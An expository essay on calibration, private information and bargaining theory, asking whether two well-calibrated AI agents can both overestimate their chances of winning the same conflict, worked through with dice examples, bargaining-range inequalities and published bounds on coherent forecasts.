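# Whether Well-Calibrated AI Agents Can Both Be Overoptimistic About the Same Conflict

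## Calibration, agreement and the odds of winning

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Statisticians have often treated calibration as a minimum requirement for anyone who states probabilities, and it is a natural requirement for AI agents that may one day decide whether to fight, or advise governments on that decision. People start wars that they expect to win and then lose. One would expect a calibrated agent to make that mistake less often, and two calibrated agents facing each other not to make it together.

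Suppose that two AI agents dispute control of a shipping strait. Each has been well calibrated over a long record of earlier contests, winning 80% of those in which it gave itself an 80% chance. Each now gives itself an 80% chance of winning the strait. There are no draws, so exactly one of them will win, yet their estimates add up to 160%. Has either agent made an error?

Two agents can both be well calibrated and still be *jointly overoptimistic* about a contest, meaning that their probabilities of winning it add up to more than one. The first agent's record covers all the contests in which it said 80%, and in most of them its opponent may have said 20% or 40%. The record doesn't restrict what the opponent says in any single contest. Calibration limits how often joint overoptimism can happen but doesn't rule it out.

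### What a good record contains

Suppose an agent has fought 1,000 contests. It gave itself a 20% chance in 300 of them and won 60, a 50% chance in 400 and won 200, and an 80% chance in 300 and won 240. The agent is calibrated because each forecast matches the share of those contests it won. A second agent that said 50% before each of its 1,000 contests and won 500 is just as well calibrated, but its forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which contests to avoid. The statistician A. P. Dawid makes the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning.

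The second agent lacks *resolution*, the degree to which forecasts separate the contests an agent will win from those it will lose. Joint overoptimism cannot arise without resolution. If two calibrated agents meet in the same contests and neither has any resolution, each always states its overall share of wins, and the two shares add up to one. Perfect resolution would also prevent joint overoptimism, since each agent would state 100% before every win and 0% before every loss. Disagreement therefore arises when agents know something, but not everything, about a coming fight.

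A single result is weak evidence of whether an agent is well calibrated. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance of winning should still expect to lose about 20 times in 100. Calibration is also always relative to a *population of contests*, the set of contests the agent's record covers. An agent with a good record in border skirmishes may have no meaningful record in large wars.

Developers can train for calibrated forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general characterisation in 1956, and describes how researchers in the 1970s made such rules a principled way to judge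 forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and lower is better. An agent that believes its chance is q and reports r expects a score of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. An agent that believes its chance of winning is 80% and reports 80% expects a score of 0.16; if it reports 90%, it expects 0.17. Misreporting in either direction worsens its expected score. Greater resolution also improves the score. The first agent above averages 0.196 over its thousand contests and the agent that always says 50% averages 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated. In both cases the score depends on the agent's own forecast and on who won, not on the opponent's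 forecast.

### Why a correct prior produces calibration

A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be, and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Dawid proved that such an agent must expect its own forecasts to be calibrated if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. An agent that forecasts an event at 80% expects its forecast to be 0.2 too low eight times in ten, when the event happens, and 0.8 too high twice in ten, when it doesn't, so its expected error is zero. Because this is true of every forecast given what the agent knew at the time, the agent expects its errors to cancel over a long run.

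This concerns only what the agent expects, and that expectation can be wrong. Dawid needs a further condition to show that the agent will actually be calibrated. Suppose the data come from some objective distribution, the agent's family of models includes it, and the agent's prior rules out no member of the family. Under mild technical conditions, the agent's forecasts then approach the objective probabilities as evidence accumulates, and its record comes out calibrated with probability one. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the user's guide to the statistics program Stan, gives a simpler version. If the true value is drawn from the prior, a 90% interval contains it 90% of the time.

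The result depends on the condition on the prior. Oakes (1985), in a reply to Dawid, showed how to construct a world in which any given forecaster is miscalibrated. If the true chance of rain each day is a function of the forecast, and that function never returns the forecast itself, then days with a forecast of 30% will see rain at some other rate, indefinitely. This has little practical importance for weather, but it has more in a contest where the opponent can guess the forecast and choose when to fight.

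Dawid's theorem applies to any subset of an agent's forecasts, not only the full record, provided that whoever picks the subset uses only what the agent knew when it made each forecast. An agent with a correct prior is therefore calibrated on Tuesdays, after defeats, and in contests at sea. But neither agent at the strait knew the other's forecast when making its own, so the theorem does not guarantee that either is calibrated across the contests in which both said 80%.

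### Where the disagreement comes from

*Private information* is knowledge about either side's strength that only one side has. In war it includes the quality of troops, plans of attack, and what an ally has secretly promised. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) lists three reasons why two leaderships might hold conflicting estimates of who would win: emotion may bias them, the problem may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different answers, or each side may have facts the other lacks.

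Fearon holds that fully rational sides can disagree about their odds of winning only if they have private information. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. This argument assumes a *common prior*, meaning that both sides would have assigned the same probabilities before either learned anything privately. Fey and Ramsay also assume a common prior in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They illustrate their analysis with a contest between two dice, each visible to only one player.

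The assumption is easier to picture for AI agents than for heads of state. Two copies of one model, given the same files, should produce the same estimate, apart from any randomness in how they run. If one copy receives one side's secrets and the other copy receives the other side's, their estimates can differ without either making a mistake. But some of the disagreement between two models with different training may be of the second kind on Fearon's list, a difference in how well each handles a hard problem.

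### What disagreement does to a settlement

Conflicting estimates matter because they affect what each side will accept instead of fighting. Fearon's bargaining model is the standard account of this.

Two sides dispute a good worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the fight costs the sides c₁ and c₂, measured as fractions of the good's value to them. Side 1 puts its chance of winning at p₁, side 2 puts its own at p₂, and neither has a taste for gambling. Fighting is then worth p₁ − c₁ to side 1, which will refuse any smaller share, and side 2 will likewise refuse anything below p₂ − c₂. The good can satisfy both demands only if they come to no more than 1:

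(p₁ − c₁) + (p₂ − c₂) ≤ 1, or p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 + c₁ + c₂.

The divisions that both sides prefer to fighting form the *bargaining range*. When the two sides agree about the odds, p₁ + p₂ equals one, and the range has a width of c₁ + c₂. Fighting destroys something, so some division would always leave both sides better off than a war, and Fearon begins by asking why they fail to find it. In his example, two players bargain over $100 and can pay $20 each to fight for it at even odds. The fight is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

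Strength by itself does not affect the width of the bargaining range. If both costs are 0.1, side 1 can end up with 0.4 to 0.6 at agreed odds of 50–50, and with 0.7 to 0.9 at agreed odds of 80–20 in its favor. The stronger side gets more, but the range is 0.2 wide in both cases. According to an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), it is a general principle that power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war.

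Disagreement about strength does affect whether a deal is possible. With costs of 0.1 each, no deal is possible once p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1.2. For the two agents at the strait, the sum is 1.6. Each insists on at least 0.7 of the good, so no division satisfies both. Their combined costs would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 for a deal to be possible. Costs are measured relative to the value of the good, so if the good is worth more and the expected damage stays the same, the threshold falls towards 1 and smaller disagreements can rule out a deal.

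Writers on the subject often confuse three conditions: each side thinks it will probably win, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one, and those estimates add up to more than one plus the combined costs of conflict. Only the third rules out every deal both sides would accept. The forecasts below are invented, and the costs are again 0.1 for each side.

| Forecasts | Both above 50%? | Sum | Above 1? | Above 1.2? | Smallest shares the sides accept |
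|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | No | 1.00 | No | No | 0.50 and 0.30 |
| 30% and 75% | No | 1.05 | Yes | No | 0.20 and 0.65 |
| 55% and 55% | Yes | 1.10 | Yes | No | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| 50% and 95% | No | 1.45 | Yes | Yes | 0.40 and 0.85 |
| 80% and 80% | Yes | 1.60 | Yes | Yes | 0.70 and 0.70 |

Two sides can both expect to win and still have a deal that both would accept, for example when each puts its chance of winning at 55%. It is also possible that no such deal exists even though one side puts its chance at 50%. Fey and Ramsay note that mutual optimism does not require both estimates to exceed 50%.

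The 1904 war between Russia and Japan resembles the fourth row. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their forces almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff told the council that decided on war that Japan's chances were fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to more than one, even though Japan's was no better than even. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to private information. Japan had the better intelligence service, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army.

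The inequality determines whether an acceptable division exists, but even if one does, the sides may not find it. Fearon shows that two sides who agree completely about the odds can still go to war if one misjudges how much the other minds the losses from fighting.

### The claim that wars begin in disagreement

The best-known version of the idea comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon). In a passage reproduced in Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* (2024), he compared diplomats to merchants whose prices are sometimes so far apart that no sale is possible. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, he studied three centuries of wars and found that leaders were typically optimistic when they began one.

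Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, applied similar reasoning to how wars end. He argued that a war continues until both sides believe a settlement would leave them better off. He also observed that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning need not sum to one, because they rest on different sources of information.

Blainey and Wittman give much the same condition for war but quite different causes. Blainey blamed moods and the evasion of reality, and held that on the eve of every war at least one nation had miscalculated. If he is right, calibration would remove the cause of war, or a good part of it. In Wittman's account, neither side need have reasoned badly, so two perfectly calibrated agents can reach the same impasse, and the loser may not have miscalculated. Fearon raises a difficulty for Wittman's account in particular. Two sides whose estimates differ only because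 their information differs could pool what they know, agree on the odds and divide the good, so anyone who says the disagreement causes war must also explain why they don't share their information. He argues that each side gains by bluffing about its strength or hiding its plans.

Scholars disagree about how much danger remains once both agents are calibrated. Fey and Ramsay argue that an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, and that two agents who take this into account will not both go on preferring war. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that sides bargain before they fight, and that a perfectly rational side will sometimes make a low offer knowing that a strong opponent will reject it and go to war. Others would say that this dispute is about ideal agents, and would expect more harm from ordinary overconfidence,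 which a forecasting record would expose. Another proposal is to require *conversation calibration*, a stricter property under which an agent's forecasts must be calibrated separately for each forecast that the other side has just stated. Two agents with this property could reach agreement by talking.

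## Why two calibrated agents can both expect to win

Fey and Ramsay open their analysis with a dice game small enough that counting every case shows how two calibrated agents can both become overoptimistic. They use it to argue that fully rational players would refuse to play, but the players already disagree about their chances before either decides whether to play.

### A contest between two dice

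Two sides each roll a fair die and look only at their own. The higher number wins, and a coin toss breaks ties so that exactly one side always wins. (In the original example, a tie is a draw.) Fey and Ramsay compare the die to a private report on something that affects a country's chances in a war, such as the quality of its troops or the reliability of its allies. A 6 is an excellent report and a 1 is a dreadful one.

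A side that rolls k beats the k − 1 lower numbers and has an even chance against its own number. All six numbers are equally likely on the other die, so its chance of winning is

(k − 1)/6 + 1/12 = (2k − 1)/12.

For example, a side with a 5 beats four of the six numbers and ties with one, so its chance of winning is 75%, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose each side forecasts exactly the chance its number gives it, and the two sides play 36,000 contests in which each of the 36 possible pairs of numbers comes up 1,000 times. Both sides then have the same record.

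| Own die | Forecast | Contests | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.7% | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 58.3% | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 25.0% | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6,000 | 500 |

The share of wins matches the forecast in every row, so both sides are perfectly calibrated. Their forecasts also have substantial resolution, and nobody who saw only one die could make better ones.

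Both sides hold a 5 or a 6 in four of the 36 pairs, which account for 4,000 contests. Each side's forecasts in these contests average 83.3%, but each side wins only 2,000 of them, or half.

The rest of the record offsets the overoptimism in these 4,000 contests. Side 1 holds a 6 in 6,000 contests. It wins all 5,000 in which side 2 holds a lower number, and 500 of the 1,000 in which side 2 also holds a 6. Its forecast of 91.7% is a little too low for the 5,000 and much too high for the 1,000, but exactly right for the 6,000 together. Side 1 cannot tell which kind of contest it is in when it makes the forecast. Dawid's guarantee of calibration does not cover the selection of contests in which both sides rolled high, because nobody can make that selection without seeing both dice.

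### Why the two forecasts need not add up to one

Fey and Ramsay's formal model shows that the dice example generalizes. They call a complete description of the situation a state of the world, and they assume that in every state the two sides' true chances of winning add up to one. Each side knows only that the state belongs to a certain group, and its forecast is its average chance of winning across that group, weighted by how likely each state is.

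In the dice contest, a state is the pair of numbers rolled. Suppose both sides have rolled a 6. Side 1 estimates its chance of winning by averaging over the six states in which it holds a 6, one for each number side 2 could hold. Side 2 does the same for the six states in which it holds a 6. The two groups share only the true state, and averages over different groups need not add up to one. Each side is still calibrated, because its average equals the share of contests it will win within its own group.

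If the sides hold i and j, their forecasts add up to (i + j − 1)/6. This is more than one whenever the dice total 8 or more, so the sides are jointly overoptimistic in 15 of the 36 possible contests. In another 15, the forecasts add up to less than one, and each side is more willing to concede than it needs to be. The forecasts are consistent only in the six contests where the dice total 7.

Only some of this disagreement prevents a settlement. If fighting costs each side 0.1 of the disputed good, as before, the two forecasts add up to more than the threshold of 1.2 only when the dice total 9 or more, which happens in 10 of the 36 contests. The sides' forecasts in those ten contests average 75%, and each side wins half of them. If the cost doubles to 0.2 for each side, the threshold rises to 1.4, and the forecasts exceed it in six of the ten.

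The ten contests differ slightly from the nine in which both sides hold at least a 4 and so both expect to win. In the original game, two players who thought only about their own dice would both agree to play in those nine. Two 4s are among the nine but leave room for a deal, since the forecasts add up to only 1.17. A 3 against a 6 leaves no room for a deal, even though the side with the 3 expects to lose.

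Suppose the sides take their forecasts at face value, fight the ten contests they cannot settle, and divide the good peacefully in the other 26. Someone who studied only the fights would conclude that both sides were badly overconfident. Sides that gave themselves a 75% chance won half their fights, and sides that gave themselves 58.3% won none. Even those holding a 6 did slightly worse than they forecast. The same sides were too modest in other contests, but those were settled and so produced no wins or losses to count.

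Blainey found that leaders were typically optimistic when they began a war. Leaders who were calibrated over all their disputes could have produced the same pattern, because disputes were most likely to become wars when both sides were optimistic. Ordinary overconfidence could also explain his finding. To distinguish the two explanations, one needs to know what leaders expected in the disputes they settled as well as in those that became wars.

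### Three states of information

The sides are calibrated whether they see no dice, one die or both, as long as they properly use what they see. How much they disagree varies greatly across these cases.

If neither side sees a die, each always forecasts a 50% chance of winning. The forecasts add up to one, so there is always an acceptable division. If each side sees only its own die, the 15 jointly overoptimistic contests appear, including the ten that have no acceptable division. If each side sees both dice, they never disagree, because both know who will win or, when the numbers are equal, that the chances are even. A side that is certain to lose will accept a share close to zero to avoid a fight, and a side that is certain to win will accept any share above 0.9.

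The table compares the three cases, with costs of 0.1 for each side. A lower Brier score is better.

| What each side sees | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Jointly overoptimistic | No acceptable division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither die | Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Its own die | 8.3% to 91.7% | 0.169 | 15 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Both dice | 0%, 50% or 100% | 0.042 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

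The forecasts improve with each row, but disagreement rises before it falls. Two sides that know nothing about their own strength agree on the odds. If each then gets an excellent assessment of its own forces and keeps it secret, both forecast better, but in more than a quarter of contests they can no longer agree on a division. An AI agent could increase disagreement in this way by reading its own side's readiness reports more accurately than any general, even if it never made an error.

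Better private assessment can also reduce the number of contests without a deal, if the other side already assesses its own strength well. Suppose side 1 looks at its die and side 2 doesn't. Side 2 always puts its chance of winning at 50%, so the two are jointly overoptimistic whenever side 1 holds a 4 or more, which is half of all contests. No deal is possible when side 1 holds a 5 or a 6, which is 12 contests in 36, compared with 10 when both sides look. A side that has rolled a 1 without looking still insists on 0.4 of the good, but it would ask for much less if it looked.

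Facts that both sides know, such as Fey and Ramsay's example that Britain is an island, do not create this kind of disagreement. If two sides start with the same information and both learn such a fact, one side's chance of winning rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, so their forecasts still add up to one.

### The objection that one of them must be wrong

In online discussions of war between AI agents, some people reject the idea that two rational agents could both expect to win. War wastes resources, they argue, so agents fight only if they disagree about how the war would go, and if they disagree, at least one of them must hold a harmful false belief. They conclude that sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome, divide the resources in proportion to it and avoid the war.

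The objection is partly right. Once the two sides have pooled everything they know, their chances of winning must add up to 100%. If their separate forecasts add up to more, at least one is higher than the pooled information would support. When one side has a 5 and the other has a 6, the side with the 5 puts its chance of winning at 75%, but would put it at 0% if it saw both dice. The side with the 6 would raise its forecast from 91.7% to 100%. If both sides have a 6, each would lower its forecast from 91.7% to 50%.

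This doesn't mean that either agent is miscalibrated. A side that says 75% whenever it holds a 5 wins 75% of those contests, so a developer would find no reason in its record to correct it. If it said 60% instead, to guard against joint overoptimism, it would still win 75% of those contests and would therefore be miscalibrated.

A forecast can therefore be well calibrated even if more information would change it. Burdzy and Pal (2019) study such forecasts in *Contradictory Predictions*. They imagine two experts who share a worldview and differ only in what they have seen, so either would reach the other's conclusions if they knew exactly what the other knew. The paper includes a small example, credited to the mathematician Jim Pitman, that can easily be adapted to describe a war.

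On average, side 1 has a secret weapon in one contest out of six, and only side 1 knows about it. In another sixth of contests, side 2's forces have a hidden defect that only side 2 knows about. The weapon and the defect never occur together. Side 1 always wins if either is present and always loses otherwise.

When side 1 has the weapon, it estimates its chance of winning at 100%. When it doesn't, five equally likely cases remain, and it wins only the one in which side 2 has the defect, so its estimate is 20%. Side 2 estimates its own chance at 0% when it has the defect. When it doesn't, it wins four of the remaining five cases, so its estimate is 80%. Both sides are perfectly calibrated, but whenever side 1 has the weapon, side 1's estimate is 100% and side 2's is 80%.

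Side 2 loses every one of those contests. Pooling information would have changed its 80% forecast but not side 1's, which was exactly right, so the objection is correct in the sense that one side's forecast was at fault. But side 2 could not have found the better number by reasoning harder about what it knew, because the contest looked the same to it as the four others in which it said 80% and won. It needed to learn about the weapon, which side 1 had good reason to hide if revealing it would have let side 2 prepare a defense.

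A developer can find miscalibration by checking an agent's own record. To test whether two agents disagree only because their information differs, someone has to give both of them everything that either knows and check whether their forecasts of winning then add up to one.

Agents can pass either test and fail the other. Two copies of a badly trained model, given the same combined files, might give the same wrong estimate. Calibrated agents can also keep disagreeing after they pool their files. An agent that sees both dice but can interpret only its own will still put its chance of winning at 75% when it holds a 5. It will be calibrated, but an opponent that can interpret both dice will disagree with it. This is Fearon's case of a problem so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different answers. Sharing more files would not help this agent, which needs to get better at using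 the ones it has.

So the argument that rational agents would agree on the outcome holds only if both have the relevant information and can use it. Rationality alone doesn't guarantee either condition. Fearon's reasons for bluffing and concealing information apply to a perfectly rational side as much as to an irrational one.

The objection that the disagreement does harm is stronger. In the ten dice contests without an acceptable division, each side wins half the time and loses 0.1 of the good by fighting, so it ends up with 0.4 on average. Both would have done better with an even split, which gives each side 0.5, even though each has the best forecast its own die allows. The loss comes from how they use the forecasts. Each side keeps the forecast it made before the dispute began, although its opponent has since rejected every division that side would accept. An opponent with a 1 or a 2 would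 have accepted one of them.

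## How often calibration allows both sides to be overoptimistic

In the dice contest, the two forecasts added up to more than 100% in 15 of 36 cases. In the secret-weapon example, they added up to 180% in one contest out of six. These figures depend on what each side knows and would differ in other contests, but calibration sets limits that hold for every contest. The limits are stricter when both sides are more confident. Two calibrated agents can both claim at least a 95% chance of winning in no more than about one contest out of 19, but they can both claim at least 60% in up to two out of three.

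### A shared record in place of a common prior

Fearon, Fey and Ramsay all assume that the two sides have a common prior. This assumption is unnecessary for agents calibrated on the same population of contests, because the population's frequencies can take the prior's place.

Probability theorists call two forecasts of one event *coherent* if both can be correct conditional probabilities, given different information, under a single probability distribution. Suppose the event is that side 1 wins. If side 2 gives itself an 80% chance of winning, its forecast of this event is 20%. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) gives an equivalent condition for coherence that is easy to check: under some distribution, side 1 wins with probability x whenever side 1's forecast of this event is x, and with probability y whenever side 2's forecast of this event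 is y.

Suppose two calibrated agents have fought each other 1,000 times, and someone draws one of those contests at random. If agent 1 gave itself an 80% chance in that contest, the probability that it won is 80%, because agent 1 won 80% of the contests in which it made that forecast. If agent 2 gave itself an 80% chance, the probability that agent 1 won is 20%, for the same reason. The random draw therefore defines a distribution under which both agents' forecasts are correct, so the forecasts are coherent.

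Theorems about coherent forecasts apply to calibrated agents however they reason, because here the theorems are facts about counting wins and losses. One agent might be a Bayesian and the other a neural network that has never represented a prior, or a lookup table adjusted until it was calibrated. But both agents must be calibrated on the same population of contests, because no single set of frequencies has to fit two records from different kinds of contest.

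The limits below don't require any two agents to have met before. In a league of many agents, each calibrated over all its own contests, a coin toss before each contest can decide which agent counts as side 1. Side 1's forecasts, pooled across the league, are then calibrated, and so are side 2's. The limits apply to the league's contests as a whole, but one pair of agents can exceed them. Two agents might both claim an 80% chance of winning every time they meet, provided that their results against other agents keep each of them calibrated overall.

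### Why the average forecasts add up to one

A calibrated side's average forecast equals the share of contests it wins. Exactly one side wins each contest, so the two shares add up to one, and so do the two average forecasts. If both sides are overoptimistic in some contests, their forecasts must therefore add up to less than one in others.

The same is true of any subset of contests in which each side wins as often as it forecast on average. This rules out some patterns of forecasts. Suppose two agents always gave themselves the same chance of winning as each other. They would then say 80% in exactly the same contests, and each would have to win 80% of them, which is impossible because only one side can win each contest. Burdzy and Pitman note that coherent forecasts can follow this pattern only if both agents say 50% every time.

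The general principle is a form of the agreement theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. He proved that two agents with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are *common knowledge*, meaning that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem in terms of averages. If each side can tell from its own information alone whether a contest belongs to some group, the two sides' average probabilities for the same event must agree over that group, so their average estimates of their own chances of winning add up to one.

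They also prove a version for groups of contests that the sides can only nearly identify. In this version, the limit on the discrepancy depends on how often the sides disagree about whether a contest belongs in the group. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves a related limit for agents whose forecasts are approximately common knowledge, and extends its results to agents who communicate through a noisy channel.

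Suppose each side treats its forecast as its true chance of winning, and the two fight only when their forecasts add up to more than one plus the combined costs of fighting. Across those fights, the sum of the two forecasts must average more than one. The two sides' shares of the victories add up to exactly one, so at least one side must win a smaller share of its fights than it forecast on average.

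In the dice contest, the forecasts add up to 1.5 on average in the ten contests that end in fighting and to 0.81 in the 26 that end in a settlement. The numbers would differ in other contests, but the average sum is always above one in the fights and below one in the settlements. Calibrated leaders who fight only when their forecasts conflict therefore inevitably produce the pattern of optimism that Blainey found at the start of wars.

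### A cap on how often both sides can be confident

The averages do not directly limit how often both sides can claim a high chance of winning the same contest. Counting the losers does.

Choose a probability p above one half. Let a be the share of contests in which side 1 gives itself at least p, let b be the share in which side 2 does, and let j be the share in which both do. Whenever both make this claim, one of them loses. But a calibrated side loses at most a fraction 1 − p of the contests in which it claims at least p. The two sides together can therefore lose at most (1 − p)a + (1 − p)b after such claims, and the contests in which both make the claim must fit within that allowance:

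j ≤ (1 − p)(a + b).

Burdzy and Pitman use this inequality, in different notation, to prove a limit on how far two forecasts of one event can differ. They do not take the following step, which turns it into a cap on joint confidence. The share of contests in which at least one side makes the claim is a + b − j, because adding a and b counts the shared contests twice. That share cannot exceed one, so a + b is at most 1 + j. Putting this into the inequality gives j ≤ (1 − p)(1 + j), and therefore

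j ≤ (1 − p)/p.

The table compares this cap with the dice contest.

| Both sides claim at least | Largest possible share of contests | Share in the dice contest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 0% |

Both agents at the strait gave themselves an 80% chance. Two calibrated agents can both be this confident in up to one contest out of four, as the following record of 1,000 contests shows.

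| Side 1's forecast | Side 2's forecast | Contests | Side 1 wins | Side 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 80% | 0% | 375 | 375 | 0 |
| 0% | 80% | 375 | 0 | 375 |

Side 1 claims an 80% chance of winning in 625 contests and wins 500 of them, which is exactly 80%. It claims 0% in the other 375 and loses them all. Side 2 has the same record, so both are perfectly calibrated. Calibration allows each side 125 losses after a claim of 80%, and all of them occur in the 250 contests where both sides made that claim. In the other 750, the side that claimed 80% was underconfident, since it always won. The same construction reaches the cap for any p above one half. Both sides claim p in a share (1 − p)/p of contests, and in each of the rest, one side claims p and wins while the other claims 0%.

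Forecasts of 0% are unusual, but excluding them changes the numbers only a little. Arieli and colleagues consider two agents that each forecast r in half of their contests and 1 − r in the other half. Translated into chances of winning, their result is that both can forecast r in at most a share 1 − r of contests. If each agent forecasts only 80% or 20%, both can forecast 80% in up to one contest in five, and they must then both forecast 20% equally often.

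The dice contest stays well below the cap for two reasons. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a side needs a 5 or a 6 to reach it. A side with a 6 claims 91.7%, so it loses less often than a side claiming exactly 75%. Also, neither side has a 5 or a 6 in 16 of the 36 contests, whereas at the cap at least one side claims 75% or more in every contest.

Dice with more faces don't bring the contest much closer to the cap. As the number of faces grows, the contest approaches one in which each side draws a number between 0 and 1, the higher number wins, and each side's chance of winning equals its own number. In that limit, both sides claim at least an 80% chance of winning in only 4% of contests. However, the limiting contest gives each side as much resolution as possible when neither side's forecast gives any clue to the other's and both sides' forecasts follow the same distribution, balanced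 around 50%. Arieli and colleagues prove that forecasts meeting these conditions cannot be more spread out than they are in this contest.

Counting winners and losers also limits which pairs of forecasts calibrated agents can make. If we choose any set of forecasts for each side and add up the wins that each side forecasts in the contests where its forecast is in its set, the total cannot exceed the number of contests in which at least one forecast is in its set. It also cannot fall below the number in which both are. Both limits hold because every contest has exactly one winner. According to Arieli and colleagues, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that calibrated agents could produce any pattern of forecasts that satisfies these limits for every choice of sets.

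### How far apart the forecasts can be

Mathematicians have mostly studied how often two coherent forecasts of one event can differ by a large amount, which is a slightly different question. In a contest, the gap between the two sides' forecasts that side 1 will win equals the amount by which their claimed chances of winning add up to more or less than 100%. If each side claims an 80% chance, their forecasts for side 1 are 80% and 20%, a gap of 60 points, and their claims add up to 160%, which is 60 points over 100%.

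Burdzy and Pal found the exact limit for large gaps. If δ is less than one half, two coherent forecasts differ by 1 − δ or more with probability at most

2δ/(1 + δ),

and some pairs of forecasts reach this figure. A gap of at least 80 points can therefore occur in at most one contest out of three, and a gap of at least 90 points in at most 18.2%. Earlier limits were looser. For a gap of 90 points, Burdzy's first result allowed 50% and a later argument by Pitman allowed 20%. Closing the small remaining difference took a proof that Burdzy and Pitman described as long and difficult.

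The theorem covers joint pessimism as well as joint overoptimism, so it overstates how often disagreement hinders a settlement. The secret-weapon example reaches the limit for 80-point gaps, but only half of those gaps come from overoptimism. The other half arise when side 2 has the hidden defect. The two sides' claims then add up to only 20%, so a deal is easy to reach.

The theorem gives a higher number than the cap because it covers more cases. If both sides claim at least 90%, the gap is at least 80 points. The theorem allows a gap that large in up to 33.3% of contests, while the cap allows both sides to claim at least 90% in up to 11.1%. The theorem's figure also includes joint pessimism and uneven claims such as 100% and 80%, where one side is below the 90% threshold.

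A gap of exactly 50 points can occur in every contest. If side 1 always says 50% and side 2 always knows who will win, their claims add up to 150% when side 2 is going to win and 50% when it is going to lose. A gap even slightly larger than 50 points can occur in at most about two-thirds of contests.

This example also has the largest possible average gap. Burdzy and Pitman show that if side 1 wins a share w of all contests, the average gap is at most 2w(1 − w). Calibrated agents therefore have less room to disagree when the sides are unevenly matched: the limit is 50 points for evenly matched sides but 18 points when one side wins 90% of the time. The average gap in the dice contest is 32 points. Because the claims add up to one on average, overoptimism and pessimism each account for half of the average gap. *Maximal Spread of Coherent Distributions* (Cichomski, 2020) proves that the average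 squared gap cannot exceed one quarter, and *Coherent distributions* (Kravchenko, 2024) gives the exact limits for every positive power of the gap when the event has a prior probability of one half.

If one side's forecast gives no clue to the other's, as with two fair dice, the maximum probability of a large disagreement is only slightly lower. *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture* (Cichomski and Petrov, 2022) shows that the probability of a gap of at least g, for g above one half, is then at most 2g(1 − g). For a gap of 80 points, this is 32%, compared with 33.3% without requiring independence. In the dice contest, such a gap occurs in only 5.6% of cases, so independence alone does not explain why its disagreements are so mild.

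More forecasters make a large disagreement more likely. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, consider n agents who forecast the same event, and ask how often at least two of them differ by g or more. For g above one half, the largest possible probability is

n(1 − g)/(2 − g),

or one if the formula gives a higher number. For two agents this is Burdzy and Pal's theorem, which the paper thereby proves in a second way. For a gap of 80 points, each additional agent adds one-sixth. Among three calibrated agents, some pair can differ by at least 80 points in half of all contests, and among six, some pair can do so every time. The average distance between the highest and lowest forecasts can reach 50 points with two agents, 59 with three and 75 with five.

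These results apply to a group of advisers or allied governments all forecasting the same war between two sides. When several rivals compete for a single prize, the limit on shared confidence is stricter, because every contest has more losers. By the same kind of counting, three calibrated rivals can all claim at least an 80% chance of winning in at most 12.5% of contests, half the figure for two rivals.

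### When one side knows the outcome

The cap applies when both sides reach the same level of confidence, but the most lopsided disagreements arise when one side knows much more than the other. Suppose side 1 always knows who will win, while side 2 knows only that it wins 80% of such contests and so always puts its chance of winning at 80%. In 1,000 contests, side 1 puts its own chance at 100% before the 200 it will win and at 0% before the 800 it will lose. Both sides are perfectly calibrated, and their estimates add up to 180% in 200 contests and to 80% in the rest.

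If fighting costs each side 0.1, side 2 always insists on at least 0.7 of the good. When side 1 knows it will lose, it will accept any share to avoid a fight, so the two can settle. When side 1 knows it will win, it insists on at least 0.9, and no division satisfies both. If each side acts on its own forecast, they fight exactly the 200 contests that side 2 will lose. Side 2 gives itself an 80% chance of winning each of these wars and loses them all, although its forecasts are well calibrated over all 1,000 contests.

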